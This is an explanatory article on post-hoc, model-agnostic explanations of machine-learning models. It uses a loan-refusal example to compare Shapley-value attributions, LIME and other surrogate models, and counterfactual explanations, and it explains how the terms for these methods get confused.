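# Feature attributions, surrogate models and counterfactuals: what post-hoc explanations of black-box models mean and how their terms are confused

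## What is a post-hoc, model-agnostic explanation?

A post-hoc, model-agnostic explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that an analyst produces by studying the model from outside, changing its inputs and recording its outputs. These explanations are studied in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the part of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of predictive models understandable to people. Much of XAI deals with trained models that are too complicated to follow by reading them.

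The usual example is a person whom a bank has refused a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses such a case to introduce its proposal, and *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) opens with one. Say the applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has lived at the same address for six years. The bank's model gives her a score of 0.42, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. (The numbers are made up, except for the incomes here and below, which come from Wachter and colleagues.) She could reasonably ask which facts counted against her, what simple rule the model follows for people like her, and what would have changed the result.

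A *feature attribution* shows which facts counted against her, using a list of numbers that divides the prediction among the input features. The division needs a starting point, because 0.42 is high or low only in comparison with another score. If a typical applicant scores 0.60, the attribution has to account for a shortfall of 0.18, and it might assign −0.14 to her income, −0.09 to her debts and +0.05 to her stable address. If she is compared with a typical *approved* applicant instead, the numbers change, although she and the model are the same. The list also doesn't show what she should do next, because −0.14 for income doesn't indicate how much more income would have been enough.

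To get the simple rule, she would need a *surrogate model*, a second, much simpler model that an analyst fits to imitate the bank's. Near her case, it might be a single rule, such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed a third of their income" (hers are at 40%). The bank's model may contain nothing like this rule. The rule is useful only if its outputs match those of the bank's model on applicants like her, and the degree of match is usually called *fidelity*. The rule could be useless for applicants very different from her, such as those with large savings. Wachter and colleagues warn that a local approximation of this kind "may be arbitrarily bad for different inputs".

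A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have changed the result. It is an altered version of her application, as close as possible to the real one, for which the model gives a different, specified output. In the example from Wachter and colleagues, an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan. Other changes might have worked too, such as paying off most of the debt, and Wachter and colleagues think that a varied set of counterfactuals will often help people more than the single nearest one. The applicant can't tell from the £45,000 figure whether her income weighed more than her debts, or what the model does with other applicants.

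### Terms and symbols

A *black-box model* is a trained model that an analyst can query with inputs but whose internals the analyst does not use, even if they are available. For example, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student. Even this small network had 941 weights, and people would have learned little from reading them.

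A *post-hoc* method explains a model after training, when the model wasn't built to be interpretable. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that such a method must treat the model as a black box, because a method that should work for every model can't assume anything about the model's internals.

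*Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, breaks the general procedure into four steps: sample some data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. The three families fit these steps fairly well and differ mostly in the last one. An attribution method averages the changes in output caused by changing each feature. A surrogate method trains a simple model on the changed inputs and the original model's predictions for them. A counterfactual search keeps only the changed input that is closest to the original and gets the desired output.

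An explanation is *local* when it concerns one prediction and *global* when it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Their companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), gives the example of a neural network that rates the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The local explanation gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad". That is a fair account of this sentence, but anyone who took it as a global explanation would wrongly conclude that the network generally treats "bad" as positive.

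The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained. The term comes from philosophy and is useful here because people often don't state what they are explaining. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) points to earlier work that separates explaining a model from explaining the part of the world it models. For example, querying a model can explain why it gave a loan applicant a low score, but explaining why people on her income default requires further assumptions about how well the model reflects the world. Explanations of the model itself can also have different explananda. Attributions explain the gap between her score and a typical one, surrogates explain how the model treats a whole group of applicants, and counterfactuals explain why she fell below the approval threshold.

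Some authors call the output the *explanans*, the Latin counterpart of *explanandum*. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) reserves "explanation" for the process of describing the explanandum, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) adopts this usage. In plain English, it is enough to call the procedure an *explanation method* and its output an *explanation*.

The symbols are few:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
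|---|---|---|
| f | The black-box model | The bank's scoring model |
| x | The original input | £30,000 income, £12,000 debt, six years at one address |
| f(x) | The model's output for x | 0.42 |
| x′ | The reference point (one input, or a distribution of inputs) for an attribution | A typical applicant, who scores 0.60 |
| g | A surrogate model | The rule about debts and income |
| x* | The altered input of a counterfactual explanation | The same application with an income of £45,000 |
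| t | The decision threshold | 0.50 |

The bank refuses the loan because f(x) < t, and x* is a counterfactual explanation only if f(x*) ≥ t. The original papers use x′ for different things. Wachter and colleagues use it for the altered input. Ribeiro and colleagues use it for a simplified version of x, often a string of ones and zeros that marks which words or image patches are present, as do Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

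### Models that explain themselves, and methods that look inside

If the bank had used a short decision tree, the applicant could have followed its branches to the refusal. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call such models glass-box models, meaning that their designers specify the decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to understand. They prefer glass-box models where feasible, and turn to post-hoc methods because nobody knows how to build many modern models that way.

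There doesn't seem to be a fixed threshold for "small enough". *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* cites two cases from an earlier review, one in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050 rules.

The same paper argues for explaining models without looking inside them. Whoever builds the model can then use whatever predicts best, and the analyst can choose a form of explanation that suits the audience. For example, the explanation can refer to words even when the model uses vectors of numbers to represent them. Because the same method works on any model, people don't have to learn a new kind of explanation when the model is replaced, and they can compare two competing models. Ribeiro and colleagues also list drawbacks. Local explanations of a flexible model may be inconsistent with one another, and where law or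 ethics demands an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal. Lending is an obvious candidate for that exception, although the literature relies heavily on loan applicants as examples.

*Model-specific* methods need access to the inside of a model. Some use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes, which a program can compute from a neural network's weights. Others record which images make a particular neuron respond. The same kind of explanation can come from either a model-specific or a model-agnostic method. Lundberg and Lee, for example, offer two procedures that estimate the same kind of attribution: Kernel SHAP, which only queries the model, and Deep SHAP, which works backwards through the layers of a network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) lists Kernel SHAP as model-agnostic, but not the version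 of SHAP for tree-based models. It also lists counterfactual explanations as model-agnostic. Yet Wachter and colleagues found theirs with ADAM, an optimiser that follows gradients, so their search needed more than queries, although trial and error could have found the same altered inputs given enough time.

So "model-agnostic" describes how an analyst computes an explanation, not what kind of explanation it is. *Methods Overview* gives an example from linear regression. If an analyst multiplies each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracts the average of that product over the data, the results are Shapley values. Most people associate this type of feature attribution with black boxes, but here the analyst computes it using the model's own coefficients.

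### Where the three families come from

Surrogates are the oldest of the three. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. The network's outputs serve as the labels, so the tree learns to copy the network, and the algorithm can generate as many extra examples as it needs where the training data are sparse. TREPAN is a global method because it produces one tree for the whole network. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes and tested them on four data sets: votes in Congress, heart disease and two tasks on DNA sequences. They measured fidelity as the share of test examples that the tree and the network classified the same way, which ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard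 algorithm learned directly from the data (81.8% against 71.0% on heart disease). Craven and Shavlik noted that TREPAN uses the network only as a black box and would work on other opaque systems.

The three papers that most later work cites appeared within two years of each other. One of them, by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model around a single input instead of imitating the whole model. One demonstration used a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Looking at individual predictions is useful because it can reveal problems like this one, which couldn't be seen from the accuracy figure.

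SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) followed in 2017. Lundberg and Lee based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. They credit several predecessors who had already applied the rule to machine learning, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who were using game theory to explain individual classifications by 2010. Their contribution was to group six existing methods, including LIME, into one class and show that only one member of the class has three properties they considered desirable.

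Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations later the same year, in a paper on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which they read as containing no legally binding right to an explanation. They wanted something that a company could give to the person affected by a decision without disclosing how its model works. Martens and Provost had earlier developed a similar method, which looks for words whose removal from a web page would change its classification. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time, and they thought counterfactuals could do all three. Freiesleben and König doubt the claim about understanding, because a counterfactual gives "only extremely limited insight into the model". They seem right about this, since each counterfactual shows only what f outputs for one altered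 input.

### One name for three objects

All of these outputs are called "explanations". The thesis to test is that they are different objects, and that much of the confusion in the field comes from giving them one name. A person can do different things with each. An attribution is a list of numbers, which she can add up and compare with the gap between f(x) and the reference output. A surrogate is a function, which she can run on an applicant the bank has never seen. A counterfactual is an input, which she can give to the bank's own model to check whether the decision changes.

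Some evidence suggests that researchers leave such things vague. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found formal definitions of the objectives of explanation in only 11%. They used a language model to read the papers and checked just 25 of its answers by hand (88% agreed with their own), so the figure is rough, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Missing definitions make it easier to mistake one kind of explanation for another, though they don't prove that anyone has. In the same team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques for it.

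The thesis also has serious evidence against it. Lundberg and Lee show that when LIME's surrogate is linear, its coefficients form an attribution, so one output belongs to two families. Taxonomies treat this overlap differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* classifies Kernel SHAP as "feature relevance" and LIME as "simplification", whereas *Methods Overview* puts both under attribution. Counterfactuals look easier to separate, and Wachter and colleagues call them and local approximations "generally incomparable". If an analyst could always derive one of the three objects from another, a shared name would do little harm, and the thesis would only be a complaint about vocabulary.

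## What does a feature attribution measure?

An attribution divides a prediction among features, and there are many ways to do this. The most common is the rule behind SHAP, which Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 for sharing a payout in games where some players contribute more together than alone. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes his rule as a default tool for post-hoc attribution. What the resulting numbers measure depends on how one defines a feature's absence. Shapley didn't have to choose a definition, because it is obvious what it means for a player to be absent from a game.

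### Dividing the prediction

When analysts apply the rule to a model, the features are the players, and the payout is the gap between f(x) and the reference output. They also need a *value function* v, a rule that gives the model's output v(S) when only the features in the set S count as present. With no features present, v is the reference output, and with all of them present it is f(x). The loan applicant scored 0.42 against a typical 0.60, and the values in between might look like this (the numbers are again made up):

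| Features present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Debts | 0.55 |
| Address | 0.65 |
| Income, debts | 0.37 |
| Income, address | 0.55 |
| Debts, address | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.42 |

The change in v when a feature joins a set is the feature's *marginal contribution* to that set. If income is added first, it lowers the score by 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.50. If it is added after debts, it lowers the score by 0.18, from 0.55 to 0.37, because this model penalizes a low income more when debts are high. There is no reason to prefer one figure over the other, so Shapley's rule averages a feature's marginal contributions over every order in which the features could be added. There are six orders, and income comes before debts in half of them, so income's Shapley value is the mean of −0.10 and −0.18, which is −0.14. The same calculation gives −0.09 for debts and +0.05 for the address.

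For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, which they consider generally infeasible for more than 20 features. Most software therefore works from a sample of the orders or, in the case of KernelSHAP, fits a weighted regression to a sample of the sets.

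Shapley values always add up to f(x) minus the reference output. Adding the features one at a time, in any order, moves v from the reference output to f(x), so the changes sum to that difference, and averaging over orders doesn't change the total. The applicant's values sum to −0.14 − 0.09 + 0.05 = −0.18. Game theorists call this property efficiency, Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and others call it completeness.

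Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency together with three other conditions: *symmetry* (features that always contribute equally get equal numbers), *dummy* (a feature that never contributes gets zero) and *additivity* (if two games are added together, so are their attributions). Additivity is the hardest to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that additivity suits models that are themselves sums. It also shows that if a model multiplies independent features that all have mean 0, every feature gets the same share of f(x). With x = (10, 0.1), for example, each feature gets half.

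The uniqueness result gives Shapley values much of their authority. But *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the conditions apply to v rather than to f, so choosing a different v for the same model gives different "unique" values. The paper also disputes Lundberg and Lee's version of the proof, which replaces symmetry with other properties. It gives as a counterexample a rule that adds the features in one fixed order. This rule has all three properties Lundberg and Lee require. Yet for a product of three inputs, each equal to 1 in a population where ones are rare, it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, while Shapley's rule gives a third to each.

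### What "absent" can mean

A model built for three inputs usually can't run on two, so the analyst has to fill in the missing values. One option is a *fixed reference*, a single chosen input whose values replace the absent ones. The result can depend heavily on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f(x) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature has an attribution of 1/2, but with (1, 0) the second feature has an attribution of 1 and the first has 0, because only the second differs from the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi see this dependence on the reference as useful flexibility. A bank could choose a reference applicant of the same age as the real one, so that age has an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only things the real applicant could change.

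The *interventional* average, which many authors call marginal, uses a whole population instead of one reference. It keeps the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

To find v for income alone, the analyst would combine the applicant's £30,000 with the debts and addresses of randomly chosen customers, and average the scores.

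The *conditional* average, also called observational, draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The analyst would now combine the £30,000 with the debts and addresses of people who earn about £30,000. If the features are independent, this doesn't change the average. In a real loan file, people on low incomes probably owe different amounts from people on high incomes, so the two averages can differ a lot.

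Even the interventional average has variants. An analyst can draw the absent features together, which preserves the dependence among them, or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can change the reference output. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the analyst draws the features together, the average output is 0.5. Drawing them separately gives 0.25.

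### A feature and its copy

An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between the two averages. The model is f(x) = x₁, which ignores x₂, but x₂ equals x₁ throughout the data. Both features have mean 0, and the input is x = (1, 1).

| Features present | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
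| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(1/2, 1/2)** |

The two averages differ only in the row for x₂ alone. The interventional average fills in x₁ with random draws, whose mean is 0. The conditional average uses only cases in which x₂ = 1, where x₁ is also always 1. Under the interventional average, x₂ contributes nothing in either order, so x₁ gets the full 1. Under the conditional average, whichever feature comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 1/2 when the two orders are averaged.

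Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The values (1, 0) show how much each input moved the function's output. The values (1/2, 1/2) show how much knowing each input helps someone predict the output, and a person who knows x₂ can predict it perfectly. Suppose a bank's file lists each applicant's salary and the income tax they paid, and its model uses salary but ignores tax. A programmer who wants to know which inputs the code uses needs the zero for tax, but a zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the scores track a sensitive fact the bank left out of the model.

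### True to the model, or true to the data?

Researchers have disagreed about which average is right since soon after SHAP appeared. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which produces the interventional average. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional average more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional average was itself the right quantity, not just an approximation.

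The argument relies on distinguishing a fact about a person from the number someone types into the model. A person's salary and tax bill are linked in the world, but anyone can type in a new salary without changing the tax bill. This intervenes on the model's inputs, and the other inputs keep their usual distribution. The analyst can compute the effect knowing only that the inputs cause the output, without knowing how the facts cause one another.

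Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphones. They took a feature's true attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and the interventional Shapley values were closer to this than the conditional ones. This adds little to the argument, because that formula is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments show how far the conditional values are from the interventional ones, but they don't show which are right.

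Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical objection. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. If a bank had deliberately kept a protected characteristic out of its model, such an attribution could make people think the model used it. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that a tiny amount of noise in the data would give all ten features identical attributions. With noise, no two patients have exactly the same value for a feature, so every conditional average covers only the patient being explained. This seems to be a fault of exact matching rather than of the conditional average itself. Matching patients with similar values avoids it, but someone has to choose how similar the values must be.

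Defenders of the conditional average reply that the interventional one uses the model's output on inputs that don't exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third feature is always the product of the first two. The interventional average ignores that relationship, so the model has to extrapolate to combinations that were not in its training data. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, argues that the output there "holds little practical relevance". *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also reports a claim from probability theory that only the conditional average is consistent with the standard axioms. That argument would be decisive if an "absent" feature were one whose value is unknown, but it probably won't persuade Janzing and colleagues, who take "absent" to mean that the value has been replaced.

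The objection about unreal inputs is harder to dismiss. In the copied-feature example, a second model, h(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, gives the same output as f for every real case, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. Its conditional values for (1, 1) are still (1/2, 1/2), but its interventional values are (3, −2). So two models can agree on every real case and still get very different interventional attributions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises fixed-reference and interventional methods for this kind of sensitivity, saying they overemphasise a model's algebraic form. Reliance on unreal inputs can also be exploited to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP uses, so the attributions look fair.

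Kumar and colleagues don't think switching to the conditional average solves the problem. It requires a model of how every set of features relates to the rest, and the results depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose f is the product of two independent features, A and B, both with mean 0 and both equal to 1 in the case at hand. Each gets an attribution of 1/2. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, A's conditional attribution rises to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If B were a sensitive characteristic and C an innocuous one that tracked it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model could disagree just because one listed C and the other didn't.

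In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. In their first test, they trained a model to predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. In their second test, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They identified more of the 40 with the conditional ranking than with the interventional one.

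Both tests are weaker evidence than they look. In the loan test, the model was linear on the scale being measured. On that scale, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average, so the interventional ranking was bound to do well. In the gene test, the model used a few genes from groups that rise and fall together, and the conditional values spread the credit back over the groups. Chen and colleagues got much the same result by training a different linear model that spreads the credit itself. Training that model took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculation for the conditional values took six hours.

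Still, Chen and colleagues seem to be right that there is no single correct average. An applicant who wants to know why this bank's model refused her should get interventional values, and Chen and colleagues think the same holds for most uses of explainable AI. A scientist who cares about the genes rather than the model may prefer conditional values. But interventional values use unrealistic inputs whatever the purpose, and choosing by purpose only identifies the cases in which an analyst may have reason to accept them.

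A third group of researchers also uses knowledge of what causes what, which requires the analyst to know the causal structure. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the absent features take the values they would have if someone set the present ones in the real world. In the copied-feature example, the attributions then depend on which feature is the original. They are (1, 0) if x₁ determines x₂ and (1/2, 1/2) if x₂ determines x₁. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a linear model in which one feature is computed from another. Accounting for this link moves half of the derived feature's credit to its source.

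Inconsistent vocabulary makes these distinctions harder to follow. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for samples that follow the causal structure of the data, which is close to the causal version and differs from what Janzing and colleagues mean by the term. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Sundararajan and Najmi among the supporters of the observational average, while Chen and colleagues correctly list them on the other side. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used software for tree-based models, default to the interventional one. Readers therefore can't tell which version a paper used if it reports only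 "SHAP values".

### Occlusion, permutation and two kinds of importance

*Occlusion* is a simpler kind of attribution. The analyst removes one feature, leaves all the others in place and records how much the output changes. With an image, this might mean covering one patch with grey. For the loan applicant, it means comparing 0.42 with the value for the other two features:

| | Income | Debts | Address | Sum |
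|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature added to an empty set | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Shapley value | −0.14 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Occlusion | −0.18 | −0.13 | +0.05 | −0.26 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual gap of −0.18. Together, a low income and high debts lower the model's output for this applicant by 0.08 more than the sum of their separate effects. Occlusion includes the full 0.08 in both features' attributions, adding each feature to an empty set includes it in neither, and Shapley's rule splits it between them. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) treats the handling of such interactions and the choice of average as the two sources of disagreement among feature-based explanations. In its framework, methods that match in both respects and measure the same kind of thing can't disagree.

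*Permutation importance* instead measures how much the model's errors increase when the analyst shuffles one column of a data set, so that every applicant gets someone else's income. The result is a single number for income across the whole data set. Unlike the attributions above, it requires knowing who actually repaid. Shuffling also creates unrealistic combinations of features, and Kumar and colleagues cite work by Hooker and Mentch showing that this can make the results highly misleading.

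People call both of these quantities "feature importance". Lundberg and Lee write that SHAP gives each feature "an importance value for a particular prediction", so SHAP values are local, while permutation importance is global. The two can differ widely. If one applicant in 10,000 has been bankrupt, bankruptcy may decide that applicant's case and have almost no global importance. A local value can also be negative, as it is for the applicant's income, and in a linear model each feature's interventional values average to zero over the data. Analysts who want a global ranking therefore tend to average the absolute values, as Chen and colleagues did with their genes.

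That average also differs from permutation importance. Suppose a model relies on the last digit of applicants' phone numbers. The digit will get large attributions because it moves the scores, but shuffling it won't make the model any less accurate on new applicants. Herbinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a global quantity based on how much the predictions vary from one based on how well the model performs. Shapley's rule can divide either quantity, or a single prediction, among the features. Kumar and colleagues trace its use for dividing up the fit of a regression back to 1987, long before SHAP, and a newer method called SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) applies it to a model's predictive performance. "Shapley importance" can therefore refer to a number about one applicant or about all of them.

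### Neither a slope nor a cause in the world

Suppose a linear model adds the same amount to an applicant's score for each extra £1,000 of income. The interventional attribution for income is that slope times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. An applicant with exactly the average income therefore gets an attribution of zero, although a raise would increase her score as much as anyone else's. People often misread the attribution as the effect of a small change in the feature.

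The mistake can also lead people to change a feature in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. Any change in x would lower her score, because 2 is the maximum, but she might take the positive attribution to mean that a higher x would raise it. A zero attribution also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions and inputs, even exactly calculated Shapley values give a relevant feature zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero attribution.

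The word "interventional" also suggests causation. Janzing and colleagues do call the inputs causes, but only of the program's output, and they explicitly exclude causal relations outside the computer. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains. If the loan applicant found a better-paid job, she might pay off some of her debts, and she might have to move house. All of these changes would affect her score, but the −0.14 for income concerns only the number entered for income. Causal Shapley values can include such indirect effects on the bank's score, but they don't show whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay the loan.

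## What does a surrogate model show, and when is it also an attribution?

An attribution for one loan applicant gives little idea of how the bank's model f treats everyone else. To find out, an analyst can train a *global surrogate*, a model that imitates f over all inputs, such as one of Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees. The tree learns from f's outputs on a set of applications, not from who repaid, so a good tree copies f's mistakes. If f refuses reliable borrowers with short credit histories, the tree should refuse them too.

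How well the tree imitates f depends on which applications the analyst checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have large savings, and the tree agrees with f on 20 of those 50 and on 940 of the other 950. Its fidelity is 96% overall but only 40% for applicants with large savings. An applicant with large savings who saw only the overall figure would greatly overestimate how well the tree imitates f in cases like theirs.

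A surrogate shows what f outputs on some range of inputs, but even a perfect match does not show which inputs f uses. If tax follows exactly from salary, a surrogate tree that splits on tax can match a model that ignores tax.

Such a tree is not an attribution, because it consists of thresholds and branches and does not give income and debts separate numbers that can be added together. A surrogate can also be an attribution when it is a weighted sum, which is the form that LIME usually fits.

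### LIME, step by step

To fit LIME's local surrogate, Ribeiro and colleagues first replace the model's own features with *interpretable features*, each of which is either 1 or 0. In a text, 1 keeps a word and 0 deletes it. In an image, 1 keeps a patch of similar pixels and 0 greys it out. The loan applicant could have three interpretable features, one each for her income, debts and address, where 1 uses her own value and 0 uses a typical applicant's.

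The program then tries random settings of the switches, rebuilds the input for each setting and records f's output. Each sample gets a weight

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where z is the string of ones and zeros, D is the distance between the rebuilt input and x, and σ is the *kernel width*. Samples that resemble the original count for more, and a smaller σ makes the weights fall off faster. The samples and their weights together make up the surrogate's *neighbourhood*.

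Finally, the program looks for the function g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The loss L is the weighted sum of the squared gaps between f's outputs and g's. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any g with more than K non-zero coefficients, so that no explanation lists more than K words or patches. Searching every set of K features would take too long, so the program picks K features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 samples, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

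The fitted coefficients are the explanation. With only three switches there are eight settings, so the analyst can use them all. Suppose that each switch that is off cuts a sample's weight to a third (a kernel width of about 0.95), and that there is no complexity penalty. For the applicant who scored 0.42 against a typical 0.60, the result is

g = 0.645 − 0.16 × income − 0.11 × debts + 0.05 × address

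where each feature stands for its switch. The three coefficients look like an attribution, but they add up to −0.22, while the actual gap is −0.18. With all the switches on, g gives 0.425, slightly more than her real score. If the analyst keeps reducing σ, the coefficients approach the occlusion values of −0.18, −0.13 and +0.05, because the samples with two or three switches off stop mattering.

Ribeiro and colleagues note two limits of this design. Switching patches on and off can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't in any one patch. A weighted sum may also fit badly if f curves sharply even close to x, so they suggest measuring the fit on the samples and reporting it with the explanation.

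### A rule instead of coefficients

In 2018, the team behind LIME proposed *anchors*, local explanations in the form of a rule. The rule must hold for x, and f should make the same decision for most other inputs that satisfy it. The loan applicant's anchor might be "income below £32,000 and debts above £10,000". *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule's *coverage* as the probability that a random input satisfies it, and its *precision* as the share of those inputs that get the same decision as x. If 120 of 1,000 applicants satisfy the rule and the model refuses 114 of them, the coverage is 12% and the precision is 95%.

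An anchor works as a surrogate for part of the input space. It predicts a refusal for any applicant inside its limits and predicts nothing for anyone else. It isn't an attribution, because it doesn't divide the score among the features, and it predicts the same refusal whether the score is 0.42 or 0.49. But its limits show which applicants it covers, while LIME's coefficients come with no such boundary.

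### How a regression produces Shapley values

KernelSHAP uses the same switches as LIME and the same kind of regression, with different weights. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. The complexity penalty has to go, and each set S of switched-on features gets the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where d is the number of features and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces g to match f exactly at the reference point and at x. Programs can use a large number instead of infinity, and *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives a million as an example.

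With three features, the other six sets all have a weight of 1/3. The regression's coefficients are exactly the applicant's Shapley values (−0.14, −0.09 and +0.05). Here are both fitted functions next to the real outputs:

| Switches on | f's output | LIME's g | KernelSHAP's g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.485 | 0.46 |
| Debts | 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.51 |
| Address | 0.65 | 0.695 | 0.65 |
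| Income, debts | 0.37 | 0.375 | 0.37 |
| Income, address | 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.51 |
| Debts, address | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.42 | 0.425 | 0.42 |

KernelSHAP's function is off by 0.04 in four of the eight rows because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce the interaction between income and debts. Adding a term for the interaction could make the fit perfect, but the coefficients would then no longer be Shapley values. The regression therefore gives an exact attribution but a mediocre surrogate. Near the applicant, with at most one switch off, LIME's function stays within 0.015 of f and imitates it better than KernelSHAP's does, although LIME's coefficients don't add up to the gap.

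*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive function that best fits the value function under these weights, and that other weights give other recognisable quantities. The link is older than SHAP. *shapr* also credits a 1988 paper by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, and Lundberg and Lee mention finding a parallel result from econometrics while preparing their manuscript. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the proof assumes the regression uses every possible set of features. When the program samples the sets instead, the coefficients are only estimates of the Shapley values.

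KernelSHAP's neighbourhood isn't local in the way LIME's is. With ten features, a set of one feature gets the same weight as a set of nine, and 70 times the weight of a set of five, so near-copies of the typical applicant count as much as near-copies of the real one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this weighting kernel with LIME's and found that the choice significantly changes how credit for non-linear effects is divided.

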